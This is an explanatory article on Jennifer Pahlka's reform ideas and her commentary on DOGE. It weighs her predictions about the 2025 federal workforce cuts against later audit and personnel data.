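# Jennifer Pahlka on DOGE and the 2025 federal workforce cuts

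## Who is Jennifer Pahlka, and what happened to the federal workforce in 2025?

Jennifer Pahlka is an American writer and government reformer. She founded Code for America, a nonprofit that helped define civic tech, the movement of technologists and designers who work to improve public services. She also helped start the United States Digital Service (USDS), a White House unit that placed experienced technologists in federal agencies. In January 2025 President Donald Trump renamed that unit and made it the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort led in its first months by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Pahlka became one of the most quoted commentators on DOGE. She had argued for years that the federal government needed large, fast change, and she continued to do so in 2025 while objecting to DOGE's methods.

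### Career

Pahlka was a deputy chief technology officer under President Barack Obama. She was trying to set up what became the USDS when Healthcare.gov, the government's health-insurance website, failed at its launch in 2013. The USDS opened in 2014. In a later ChinaTalk interview, *Jen Pahlka*, she cited that episode as her best example of a government that changes only in a crisis. She also sat on the Defense Innovation Board, an outside panel that advises the Pentagon on technology and management.

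Her book *Recoding America* (2023) describes "archaeological" layers of policy and process that serve the bureaucracy better than the public. Its biggest hero is a career official, Yadira Sánchez of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, who kept pressing colleagues to build a service that doctors could use. Pahlka is now a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington.

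Readers of the book told her that her ideas had no political constituency, and Kumar Garg, a philanthropy adviser, suggested raising money to build one. That led her and others to launch the Recoding America Fund in October 2025 to pay for work on state and federal capacity. According to FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government*, the Fund aims to raise $120 million and operate for six years, a term meant to outlast the current political moment while keeping its staff working urgently. Former aides to both parties run it. Arnold Ventures, Alta Futures and the Packard Foundation backed it early, but its chief executive, Anne Healy, said at the launch that it still had "significant fundraising to do." The Packard Foundation's *Digital Harbor Foundation Inc* page lists two 2025 grants for the Fund, of $150,000 and $500,000. StateScoop reported that the Fund joined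 a $10 million round of grants for state benefits systems in 2026.

### Her theory before DOGE

In December 2024, Pahlka and the British reformer Andrew Greenway set out a program for the incoming administration in *The How We Need Now*. Pahlka and Greenway (2024) argue that American politics focuses on what government should do and neglects state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. They blame government's failures on structures and habits rather than lazy staff.

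Pahlka uses the term "procedural bloat" for the procedure that agencies accumulate over time. It grows in a cycle. Critics who worry that an agency is unaccountable demand more process, and officials who fear criticism rely on that process to protect themselves. The extra steps slow the agency down and make its results worse, so critics demand still more process. The Defense Department's main procurement framework has grown from seven pages to more than 2,000. Lawsuits reinforce the cycle, because an agency defends itself in court by showing that it followed procedure, and its opponents look for a step it missed. Nearly every addition is sensible on its own, so it is hard to argue for removing any one of them.

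Rules also become more rigid as they pass down through the bureaucracy, a process Pahlka and Greenway call the cascade of rigidity. A law states a broad principle, each layer turns it into narrower instructions, and staff at the bottom apply those instructions literally. Their example is federal hiring. Lawmakers wrote general rules against bias and nepotism. In practice, applicants now rate their own skills, personnel staff check the paperwork for literal matches, and people who know the work have no say until only the applicants who understand how to fill in the forms are left.

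Their other main target is "waterfall" planning, in which each stage of a project follows the last and nobody goes back. It can suit a submarine, because engineers know the water pressure at a given depth, but it suits a benefits program badly because people, laws and other agencies keep changing during the work. For such problems they want "test-and-learn," which means trying something on a small scale, adjusting it based on the results, and taking the lesson back to whoever wrote the policy. They describe a law on Medicare payments that let small medical practices report their data together in "virtual groups." Staff read this as an order to build a social network, a "Facebook for Doctors." A technologist on loan from the USDS doubted this, broke protocol by asking the House's legislative lawyers directly, and learned that Congress had wanted only to make reporting easier.

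California's application for food assistance shows the same problem from the applicant's side. When Code for America began work on it, the application had 212 questions, took 45 minutes and required a computer. California also had one of the country's lowest participation rates. In KFF Health News' *She Co-Founded the Office That Became DOGE. Now, She Sees ‘Irresponsible Transformation.’*, Pahlka said the designers had started by asking which policies they needed to comply with, when they should have asked what would be easy to use. Code for America's version works on a phone and takes less than ten minutes.

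Pahlka and Greenway grouped their remedies under four headings:

1. "Hire the right people and fire the wrong ones." This means rewriting civil service rules so that managers can do both.
2. "Reduce procedural bloat." Agencies and Congress would prune old rules and leave opponents fewer procedural grounds for a lawsuit. Pahlka's stock example is the New Jersey labor commissioner who, when legislators berated him over a backlog of unemployment claims, brought in boxes holding 7,119 pages of active regulations.
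3. "Invest in digital infrastructure." Government would fund lasting teams that keep improving a product, in place of one-off projects, and would build shared platforms and more expertise of its own. The same heading covers "rightsizing" the restrictions on its use of AI.
4. "Close the loop around outcomes." Legislators would check whether the laws they have passed work, and ask agencies which mandates stand in the way.

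Pahlka gave KFF Health News the same four points in mid-February 2025, when agencies were already pushing thousands of workers out. The Recoding America Fund later adopted them in milder words: the right people, the right work, purpose-fit systems, and test-and-learn. She calls these together the operating model of government, meaning how government hires, sets procedures, acquires its systems and learns from results, whatever the policy. She told ChinaTalk that the present model dates from the industrial era and that government had "slapped websites on the front end of it."

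### DOGE, from announcement to expiry

Trump announced DOGE in November 2024 and chose Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, a former Republican presidential candidate, to lead it. Musk talked about cutting $2 trillion from federal spending. He also promised that DOGE's final step would be "to delete itself" (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026, *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*). Ramaswamy left almost immediately and is running for governor of Ohio.

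On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). Its stated purpose was "modernizing Federal technology and software." The order renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, keeping the initials USDS, and moved it out of the White House budget office to report to the chief of staff. It also created a temporary organization within the service that would end on July 4, 2026. Every agency was required to form a DOGE team of at least four people and give the service prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems.

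The staff cuts began within days. On January 28 the administration offered most federal employees "deferred resignation," which let them agree to leave by September 30 and stay on paid leave until then. The emailed offer was titled "Fork in the Road," a title Musk had used for a similar message at Twitter in 2022. In February the administration ordered agencies to prepare large-scale reductions in force, the legal procedure for federal layoffs, which restricts how an agency chooses whom to lay off.

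Dismissing probationary employees, who have weaker protection against dismissal, was quicker. These are people in their first year or two in a post, including experienced staff who have just become supervisors. Agencies began dismissing them in large numbers in February 2025. Two federal district courts then ordered reinstatements at about 20 agencies, but higher courts suspended both orders. In September, one of the two district courts held that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss these workers. The government appealed.

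The old digital teams shrank in the same weeks. On February 25, 21 employees of the renamed USDS resigned together, writing that they would not "carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions." Others had already quit or lost their jobs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, states in *DOGE* (2026) that the service had 230 people in August 2024 and that the administration reported 49 full-time equivalents for fiscal year 2025. Full-time equivalents measure hours worked, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

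18F, the other central technology team, closed altogether. It started in the same year as the USDS as an in-house consultancy within the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles federal buildings and purchasing. By 2024 it counted 450 projects, including work on Direct File, the tax agency's free filing system. Weeks before the closure, Musk wrote that 18F was "deleted," reposting an account that called it a "far left government computer office." At about one in the morning on March 1, 2025, Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran GSA's technology arm, emailed the staff that the administration had identified 18F as "non-critical." Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported about 85 dismissal notices, while Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) cited employees who said the closure affected about 90 people.

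Musk left in May 2025, when he reached the 130 days a year that the law allows a "special government employee." Layoffs continued after he left. During the government shutdown that October, agencies issued new layoff notices, a court blocked them, and Congress canceled them in the November law that reopened the government. The same law barred most new layoffs until the end of January 2026.

In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" as a centralized entity, though he later clarified that its principles "remain alive and well" (Fortune, 2025). The temporary organization formally expired at its deadline, July 4, 2026. The order set no end date for the wider US DOGE Service, which is still recruiting. In April 2026 the White House asked Congress for $35 million for the service, and in June its acting administrator, Amy Gleason, said it was "largely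 continuing that same mission" as the old Digital Service. A Washington Post analysis, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026), found that nearly two dozen people DOGE had hired or vetted still worked in government that July.

### How many people left, and how

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) provides the most useful count because the auditors asked agencies directly how each person had left. At the 22 large agencies that answered, employment fell 11.3%, from 2,268,585 in December 2024 to 2,012,614 in January 2026. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined.

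| How people left the 22 agencies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resignations and retirements | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignations | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Early retirements tied to layoffs or reorganization | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Resignations or retirements in place of dismissal or demotion | 2,235 | 0.6% |
| Dismissals of probationary employees | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Other dismissals, including expired temporary appointments | 39,848 | 10.5% |
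| Reductions in force | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Deaths, transfers and other | 11,252 | 3.0% |

Dismissals and layoffs together make up about 14% of departures, and some of those were temporary jobs that had ended. Most people resigned or retired. Deferred resignations were legally voluntary, but employees weighed the offer while agencies were preparing layoffs. The probationary figure is a poor guide to how many people received dismissal letters early in 2025, because courts later ordered reinstatements. OPM's own releases also made dismissals harder to count. In *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE*, the Partnership for Public Service complained that the agency had moved performance-based dismissals into an "other" category alongside deaths.

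Counts from OPM's database cover more agencies and give a similar total. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* finds that the workforce fell 12% between September 2024 and January 2026, to 2,035,344, with 10,436 layoffs. That layoff figure is higher than GAO's partly because it includes the US Agency for International Development, the foreign-aid agency, which shrank from 4,895 employees to 258 and did not answer GAO's request. In December 2025 Kupor gave an earlier tally of 317,000 departures, including about 24,000 involuntary ones, of which 17,000 were layoffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). His layoff figure is well above both later counts, which are based on fuller personnel records.

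People leave the government every year, so the total number of departures in 2025 overstates the change from earlier years. Pew Research Center counts 348,219 separations in 2025, about 156,000 more than the 192,562 in 2024. New hires fell by about 147,000, from 263,433 to 116,912, so the hiring freeze did nearly as much to shrink the workforce as the extra departures did.

Most of the decline came late in the year. Axios' *Charted* (2026), using the Labor Department's broader payroll figures, shows 162,000 people leaving the federal payroll in October alone, mostly because deferred resignations took effect. Losses varied widely by agency: between December 2024 and January 2026, the Department of Education lost 45.6% of its staff, GSA 36.8%, OPM 33.9% and the Treasury 26.1%, while Homeland Security shrank by less than 1%. More than 17,000 of those who left across the government in 2025 worked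 in information technology or telecommunications, according to OPM data reported by MeriTalk. Agencies laid off 435 of them, and 8,910 took deferred resignation.

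## Where did she see an opening for real reform?

### Advice to DOGE before it took office

In November 2024, when DOGE was still a plan for an advisory group outside government, Pahlka was sympathetic to its purpose but objected to its approach. "I understand and validate the problem that they're trying to solve," she said in FedScoop's *Trump wants a DOGE. An Obama-era tech official has some tips*. An outside group could advise the president and his budget director, but it would depend on executive action, which cannot rewrite the laws on federal hiring and firing. She wanted Musk and Ramaswamy to take civil service reform to Congress. She also wanted them to start by talking to public servants who had been trying to remove obstacles for years, and to the think tanks that knew those people. She understood why newcomers would keep their distance from Washington's way of thinking, but she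 thought they were giving up their greatest leverage by doing so.

FedScoop asked the Trump transition team about her comments. Brian Hughes, the team's spokesman, replied that the effort would target waste, fraud and excess regulation, but he did not mention Congress.

Pahlka also disliked the word "efficiency," because it "just speaks to cuts," and preferred "effectiveness." She said that people want disaster relief to arrive sooner and the tax agency to answer the phone, and that cutting staff without other changes makes them wait longer. She would accept talk of efficiency if it meant clearing away accumulated policy and procedure.

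She compared that clearing to a controlled burn, the small fire that land managers set on purpose so that dead growth does not feed a large one. Experienced officials know which rules protect people and which only slow the work, so they could clear out the useless ones "without creating a mega-fire." She described the procedure a few months later, in Masters of Scale's *Musk's DOGE agency and the real need to declutter government*. When officials say a change is illegal, as they often do, the reformer has to find out what is actually blocking it. A manager can rewrite a predecessor's memo, but changing a regulation requires the agency to publish a proposal and take public comments, and only Congress can change a statute. Pahlka thought earlier administrations had done this work far too slowly, and that DOGE was sometimes skipping it and "just ignoring the law entirely."

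The weak point in her plan was its reliance on Congress, which she considered ineffective. In March 2025 she told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025), that members of Congress privately know their laws often do not work, and that she had no simple answer to their passivity. She expected disruption to push Congress to change. Musk, she later heard, had no confidence that Congress would act at all, and he bypassed it.

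### Layoffs by performance

Ramaswamy had talked of dismissing half the federal workforce, which Pahlka called the "Thanos strategy," after the Marvel villain who wipes out half of all life. She told FedScoop that the law on reductions in force does not let agencies choose whom to lay off based on performance. This is slightly overstated, since good ratings earned employees extra credit toward seniority, but type of appointment, veteran status and length of service counted for more. She said layoffs would fall on the newest and most junior people, including some of the innovators, and leave agencies mostly with those who had been there longest.

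Pahlka wanted Congress to change the law first, so that agencies could hire through proper assessments of skill and remove underperformers on reasonable terms. They could then base a reduction in force on performance. She was surprised that Musk, who came from an industry that prizes merit, would not do "the little bit of extra work."

This remedy would change who leaves, but it does little to justify cuts on DOGE's scale. Pahlka told Cowen that underperformers are a very small part of the civil service, even if they drive their colleagues crazy. Many of the people who slow government down were hired to stop things and do that job well. She also wanted civil servants to keep more protection against dismissal than private employees have, so that a scientist can contradict an administration without being fired. Making dismissal easier makes political independence harder to protect, and she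 did not say exactly how she would balance the two.

In a late 2025 interview with Big Think, an online magazine, she gave the example of Denver, where Mayor Mike Johnston faced a budget shortfall. By her account, he set out to protect services, looked for jobs that the city could automate, and moved people into vacant posts. Where he still had to make layoffs, he would lay off underperformers rather than people the city had hired "last week or last month."

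Local reporting confirms that Denver's Career Service Board changed the city's layoff rules in July 2025 to count performance, skills and abilities alongside tenure, despite loud opposition (Axios, *Denver adopts sweeping new rules for looming layoffs*, 2025). The city then scored employees with a "ranking tool" that gave years of service a 25% weight (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

Denver city records showed that the roughly 170 layoffs fell disproportionately on women and on early- and mid-career staff, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). That fits poorly with the idea that the method shields newer employees. The city also lost long-serving staff, including a manager with 35 years in the job. The Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2026) put the total loss at more than 1,158 years of experience among nearly 160 employees, or about seven years each. Pahlka's example depends on the people who left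 being the weaker performers, but none of these figures measures performance.

Some of those laid off, and some elected officials, accused Johnston of punishing critics. Axios' *Johnston faces accusations of retaliatory layoffs in City Hall "purge"* (2025) reported that the city clerk, Paul López, called the layoffs "part of a deliberate, hand-selected purge." The accusation is unproven, but the new rules made it easier to raise, because performance scores depend on a manager's judgment and are harder for outsiders to check than a seniority list. Denver also released details of its layoffs only under legal pressure.

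### Cowen's case for breaking things

In the March 2025 interview, Cowen said that orderly reform may be impossible. In about forty years of living near Washington, he had seen nobody succeed in reforming how agencies work. He suggested that the best option left might be to break a lot of things at once and let the next administration put some of them back together. He said the first two years would seem terrible, but in 8, 12 or 16 years the country might be glad they happened.

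Pahlka said she did not know what would happen, but felt sad that nobody had tried a more orderly way. Cowen answered that people had tried, and mentioned Al Gore's "reinventing government" program of the 1990s. Pahlka replied that Gore's program came at the start of the digital era and relied on setting and chasing targets. She thought later efforts had been too respectful of existing institutions, and that nobody had attempted "responsible disruptive change." When Cowen asked whether such a thing exists, she laughed and said she didn't know.

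He then asked why the US Agency for International Development shouldn't be dismantled and its good parts rebuilt. He thought its best programs were great and the agency was worth its cost overall, but it had never been willing to drop the bad programs. Pahlka said she had had the same thought, and turned to the Pentagon, which she knew better. She said the Defense Innovation Unit had extraordinary talent, the support of several defense secretaries in a row, and good results, but the department as a whole was still not meaningfully more agile. Most people there wanted change, she said, but the system resisted anyone who attempted it.

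She illustrated this with a story from an off-the-record event. She said the country would be safer with a smaller defense budget, and felt awkward because a senior Air Force official was sitting next to her. He told the room she was right, but that the cut needed to be 50%, because cuts of 15% or 20% had never shocked the system enough to change how it behaved.

Pahlka admitted to Cowen that she had "in a sense, been an advocate for this kind of shock to the system." When Ramaswamy proposed dismissing half of all federal employees according to the last digit of their Social Security numbers, she was alarmed to notice that his idea and hers "rhyme." She saw a difference, which was that she wanted government to work. She thought it could be smaller and better, but she could not always tell whether DOGE cared about making it better. The Air Force story explains why an agency can absorb a moderate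 cut without changing, but it does not show that a huge cut produces a better agency. Pahlka would not commit to a 50% cut.

Cowen asked Pahlka to name something outside defense that she would halve, with no promise about what would replace it. She could imagine cutting something "quite deep" but named no target, and instead described a way to choose one. Every agency, she said, contains "go energy," the people trying to build something, and "stop energy," the people and rules that hold them back. Her example was the Direct File tax-filing team, which worked faster and more cheaply than government usually does, while ten times as much infrastructure surrounded it and got in its way. She wanted a better balance between the two, but would keep some stop energy because it is necessary.

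The size of a cut therefore matters less than which jobs it removes. If an agency has ten people stopping things for every one building them, halving both groups leaves the ratio at ten to one. Cuts that start with whoever is easiest to dismiss can make the ratio worse. Pahlka said reformers have to find the stop energy before they cut, "or you're just getting rid of the go energy first." Three days before the recording, the administration had closed 18F, which had worked on Direct File.

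Cowen doubted that analysis had to come first. He said the New Deal created agencies very quickly with little analysis, and many ran badly at the start. Pahlka agreed that government needs far more tolerance for mistakes. When she objected that some cuts were landing in the wrong places, he said that this was part of chaos and that people could rebuild later. He added that the moment was remarkably orderly by global historical standards, which she conceded was fair.

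Pahlka argued that government should be judged by how quickly it recovers from a failure, and that it recovers best when it fails early and on a small scale. But DOGE was taking risks with systems that serve everyone, while pushing out people whose specialized knowledge would be hard to get back.

Much of the disagreement is about whether government can rehire people with the skills it loses. If it can, breaking things first means a few bad years, but otherwise Cowen's later rebuilding would have little expertise to draw on. His argument is also hard to test before the 2030s because of its timescale. In proposing her alternative, Pahlka did not say who would carry out the analysis or how reformers would keep it from becoming another slow procedure.

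### Advice to Democrats

Early in 2025, Pahlka also wrote a New York Times essay on how her own side, the Democrats, should respond to Musk, which the blogger Lambert excerpted in *This Is How Democrats Can Counter Elon Musk*. She warned them against becoming Musk's "operational opposite," because they would then be defending a status quo that voters considered broken. She wanted "deproceduralization," by which she meant deregulating government itself rather than the private sector.

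Her evidence was the gap between what the Biden administration had enacted and what people could see. A $42 billion broadband program from 2021 had not connected any households by December 2024. A $7.5 billion investment in car chargers had reportedly produced 47 stations. In focus groups, voters who had switched from Joe Biden to Trump said that Trump was at least doing something visible. They said this in Trump's first weeks back in office, before most of the departures took effect, so it shows that they wanted action more than that they approved of the results.

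In the Masters of Scale interview, she said that her motives and DOGE's seemed very different, but that both wanted to bring in technical talent and had less patience with the way things were. She put some of the blame on reformers like herself, who she said had been too protective of the status quo for perhaps 20 years. She said more impatience earlier might have avoided what she called an "irresponsible kind of transformation." She put her advice in the title of an April 2025 newsletter post, "Opposite is not a winning strategy."

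Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan who follows Pahlka's work closely, thought a "sharp, sharp contrast" with DOGE was a good strategy because conflict gets attention. He and Pahlka debated this at a Georgetown University event in 2025, and he published the exchange as *A conversation with Jen Pahlka*. More people heard of 18F and the US Digital Service when DOGE destroyed them than ever before.

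Pahlka largely agreed that there was a contrast to draw with DOGE, but she wanted to keep its ambition and speed. She feared that reformers would believe DOGE had dismantled the government and would try to rebuild what had been there before. In her view, DOGE had dismantled very little. It ignored procedures without removing them, and it cut staff but left the unproductive work in place. The difficult conversation about which rules to keep had not yet happened.

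She also asked what Democrats would be contrasting themselves with if DOGE were gone in three months. Moynihan replied that they could present themselves as people who serve and build, after an administration that grabbed and smashed. But he struggled to imagine a progressive version of DOGE, which he said could be bold because Trump cared little for the niceties of governing and had the richest man in the world, who owned a social media platform, to do the work. Pahlka said that people leaving Democratic states for Republican ones should count as enough of a crisis to produce one. That would give Democrats a reason to be bold, but her answer didn't address where they would get the power.

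Moynihan has since moved somewhat closer to Pahlka's view. In *The Department of Now*, published on December 1, Moynihan (2026) calls DOGE a failure but says that its replacement "cannot be what came before." People who had worked in the old digital units repeatedly told him they lacked the power to modernize services. He proposes a new department that has this power and insists that it answer to Congress and the public. He emphasizes accountability more than she does because he sees DOGE as a case of private interests capturing the state.

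### Was DOGE worth engaging at all?

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argued in early 2025 that reformers should have nothing to do with DOGE. Its *DOGE is not worth engaging* addresses "good-faith proponents" of state capacity without naming Pahlka. It accepts much of her diagnosis, agreeing that progressives have neglected government's ability to carry out policy and that putting procedure ahead of outcomes has backfired. But it describes DOGE as a bad-faith effort to shrink government and make room for tax cuts, and traces that effort to an offhand remark by Musk that a third of the government could be cut without harm.

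It also offers a different explanation for why government performs badly, that it has too few staff. Civilian federal workers made up 2.33% of US employment in 1979 and 1.53% in 2019. Their pay fell from about 10% of federal spending in 1979 to 5.6% in 2023. On this view, slow asylum decisions and uncollected taxes come largely from understaffing, and cutting staff can only make both problems worse.

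Pahlka had little answer to the charge that DOGE was acting in bad faith, and she came close to conceding it when she told Cowen that DOGE might simply want a smaller government. Her hope that DOGE would work with Congress was also disappointed. She told Big Think that many DOGE staff had read *Recoding America* and a lot of them took it seriously, but she gave no example of a decision it changed.

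Pahlka traced California's overlong food-assistance application to a generous budget, which the state spent on expensive vendors and too many requirements. Maine spent far less and had one of the country's highest participation rates. "It wasn't lack of resources. It was too many resources," she told Cowen. That example concerns spending on software rather than staffing, though, and another of hers suggests that too few staff can also be a problem. When she found an intruder in her Oakland home, her emergency calls went unanswered for about 15 minutes and the police came two days later. She blamed paperwork, which she said takes up 85% of officers' time, but also said the city did not have enough people.

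The Institute's figures are also inconclusive. Much of the growth in federal spending is in benefit payments, and paying out twice as much does not take twice as many staff. The employment figures also leave out the work contractors do. Agencies can have both too few staff and too much procedure, and each problem makes the other worse, since a small staff with too much paperwork has even less time for the public.

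The objection is stronger against treating DOGE as a partner than against Pahlka's advice to Democrats, which would hold even if everyone at DOGE had acted in bad faith. She thought voters wanted large changes in how government works, and that a party offering only to restore the old system would lose them.

### The 2026 argument about political openings

By April 2026 she was describing DOGE as an event reformers could use. (Roughly) Daily's *The greatest danger in times of turbulence is not the turbulence* excerpts at length her essay "A Three Horizons Framework for Government Reform." The essay borrows a model from Anthony Hodgson, a writer on systems change. The first horizon is the present system, which still functions but fails in important ways. The second is the turbulent transition to a new system, when reformers do their work. The third is the system they want, which already exists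 in scattered places.

Some of that work helps the new system emerge, while other work helps the old one survive by making it just tolerable enough to relieve the pressure for deeper change. Pahlka put much of her own career, including Code for America, in the second group. She thought such work had often been the right choice when structural change was politically impossible, but had become a dangerous one now that shocks were coming faster. DOGE was one of those shocks. Leaving aside the harm its methods had done, she wrote that it had shown everyone how brittle government was, and that arguments for structural change, which had made no progress before, now had "political openings."

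She had a stake in this conclusion. She chairs the board of the Recoding America Fund, she asks philanthropists for more money in the essay, and she learned of the framework through an official at the Packard Foundation, one of the Fund's early backers. She also admitted that there is no objective test for telling work that transforms a system from work that props it up.

Some evidence suggests an opening in the states. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Plotting Government Efficiency in a Post-DOGE World* describes new digital teams in New York City and Virginia, both including former US Digital Service staff. More than 4,000 people applied to join New York's. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, said that DOGE was "correct in identifying that people want things to work better" but that it then broke things further, a view close to Pahlka's own. On the right, Boehm (2025) argued in *Why DOGE Mattered*,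 published in the libertarian magazine Reason, that DOGE had failed to cut spending but had shown politicians that they need not fear radical proposals. Thirteen state legislatures set up committees modeled on DOGE in 2025, and Texas wrote its new Regulatory Efficiency Office into law.

DOGE may not have caused all this, and it may not amount to structural change. Several of the Democratic states' digital teams, including Pennsylvania's and Maryland's, predate Trump's return. A team that builds a better website for an unreformed agency may be doing the sort of work Pahlka now worries about. Virginia's team comes closer to what she wants, because it also plans to take on procurement and hiring. In 2024 she asked DOGE to seek a federal civil service law, and a year later it was still on her list of things to ask Congress for.

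DOGE may also have made it harder to win support for her program. Moynihan warns in *The Department of Now* that the next administration will be strongly tempted to restrict technological tools, because DOGE showed how much power comes with control of data and payment systems. DOGE got past many formal limits by ignoring them, and the natural response is to add more limits.

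## What damage did she warn of, and what has happened since?

Pahlka made her main predictions about DOGE between November 2024 and June 2025, before most of the departures took effect. Federal auditors have since published enough to check some of those predictions.

### New staff and innovators

In November 2024 Pahlka told FedScoop that layoffs would hit "the newest people and the lowest levels," including some of the innovators. She based this on the rules for reductions in force, or formal layoffs, which favor employees with longer service. Those rules ended up affecting few people, because formal layoffs made up about 2% of departures in 2025, according to GAO. Nearly all of those layoffs were at the Departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services.

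Newer staff were more exposed to the dismissals of probationary employees, which were as arbitrary as she had feared. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had more than 16,000 probationary employees around the time it sent termination notices in February and March 2025. The inspector general who audits the agency found that the IRS "did not consider individual employee performance," according to an extract in The Jackpot's *IRS Terminated Probationary Employees Without Following Internal Procedures and Considering Individual Performance*.

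GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) compares departure rates at 11 agencies with health or safety missions. About 19% of probationary employees left in 2025, compared with 15% of all employees, but the gap varied widely.

| Agency or bureau | All employees who left | Probationary employees who left |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Security Administration | 11.2% | 47.0% |
| Department of Energy | 19.0% | 34.3% |
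| Department of Agriculture | 30.2% | 41.6% |
| Department of Defense | 14.1% | 14.4% |
| Department of the Interior | 30.9% | 22.4% |

Interior's figures show the opposite pattern partly because of the National Park Service. Although 7,625 people left the Park Service during the year, its workforce shrank by only about 2,900, which suggests that many of those who left were seasonal workers.

The overall gap of four percentage points gives modest support to Pahlka's prediction. New recruits often quit faster than longer-serving staff in an ordinary year, and GAO's comparison covers only 2025, so it can't show whether the gap was unusual. The probationary group also includes new supervisors. Nearly four in five probationary employees who left did so voluntarily, about the same share as among all employees who left.

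The hiring freeze may have done more to age the workforce. The Defense Department's probationary staff fell by about 44,700 in 2025, but only 20,204 probationary employees left. The rest of the decline came from people finishing probation faster than recruits arrived. MeriTalk reported that Max Stier, who runs the Partnership for Public Service, said the share of federal employees under 30 fell from about 8.9% to 7.9% in a year. In March 2026, Kupor told Fortune that close to half of federal employees were within 10 years of retirement age and that the government needed more early-career employees (Rogelberg, 2026).

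Pahlka was therefore right that the government would lose young and new staff, but mostly wrong about how this would happen. Personnel records do not show which employees were innovators, so the evidence for her prediction about them comes from cases such as the closure of 18F.

### People who rely on benefits

In mid-February 2025 she told KFF Health News that DOGE had not shown much concern about the harm its cuts could do to people on benefits, and called the cuts "very indiscriminate." She agreed that better technology could reduce fraud, provided it also got benefits to the people who needed them. But she said improving a computer system was very different from "illegally stopping payments without Congress' permission."

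DOGE did choose some targets without knowing what they were for. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an audit of the savings DOGE published online, describes a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical sites. DOGE marked the contract for termination, then dropped the idea after defense officials explained the work, but continued to claim $1.7 billion in savings from it on its website. DOGE also listed 679 office leases as terminated in March 2025 and later removed 415 of them. Agencies canceled some deferred resignations they had approved, to avoid critical vacancies. These reversals support calling the cuts "indiscriminate," but they also show that officials caught some of the mistakes.

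There is less evidence of harm to people on benefits. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* links the cuts to slower services, including slower replies to Social Security beneficiaries' questions. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that opposed the cuts. Its account is plausible given GAO's figures, which show that 8,146 people left the Social Security Administration in 2025 and that the agency hired 91. But staff numbers do not show how long callers waited or whether anyone missed a payment.

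Outsiders also cannot trace all the harm through DOGE's list of canceled grants, because GAO could not identify about a fifth of them in federal spending records. Those grants accounted for more than half of the claimed grant savings. Pahlka's warning is reasonable on this evidence, but nobody has yet measured the damage.

Her distinction between stopping payments and fixing systems has held up better. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* (2025) warned that early DOGE actions had "dubious legal grounds," which made them less likely to last. Congress later rejected most of the president's attempts to close agencies. Trump requested no money for the national service agency AmeriCorps, but lawmakers gave it $1.25 billion, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*.

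### Specialized knowledge and tax collection

Pahlka said on Conversations with Tyler in March 2025 that Social Security checks were still going out, but that a stoppage "very well could happen." She judged the damage by how quickly the government would recover, and she doubted that it could easily rehire people with specialized knowledge.

The most detailed evidence comes from the IRS. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, TIGTA (2026), reported in June 2026 that 31,273 employees, about 30% of the agency's workforce, left or took an incentive to leave between January 2025 and January 2026. They included a third of its revenue agents, who audit the financial records of people and businesses. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reports that the agency had hired about 2,000 people to refill selected posts by January 2026, or roughly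 one for every 15 who left.

FedScoop reported that the IRS technology department shrank by 42%. Nearly a third of that reduction came from moving 1,143 people to the chief operating officer's staff, so their knowledge stayed in the agency. IRS officials said the move was meant to support that office's work and had nothing to do with performance.

TIGTA published a second report, on tax enforcement, on August 31, 2026. The number of staff who audit taxpayers or collect overdue tax fell from 27,217 to 19,612 during fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The small business and self-employed division, which usually brings in the most enforcement revenue, opened no new audits from March to September. According to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026), TIGTA attributed the pause to uncertainty about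 what resources would be available. Revenue from audits fell 35%, and Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) concluded that billions of dollars had gone uncollected.

The 35% drop in audit revenue followed a 41% rise the year before, when the IRS was hiring with money from the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, so revenue ended up about 8% below its 2023 level. Staffing also ended fiscal 2025 close to its 2023 level, but it had fallen by a further 2,100 by January 2026.

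Other revenue made up for part of the loss, so total enforcement revenue fell by only about 5%, from $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion, according to Don't Mess With Taxes. The drop was this small partly because the IRS had resumed sending automated notices, including 3.2 million to people who had not filed a return, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. The notices fit Pahlka's view that software can take over some work, but DOGE did not build the system that sends them, which the IRS had paused during the pandemic.

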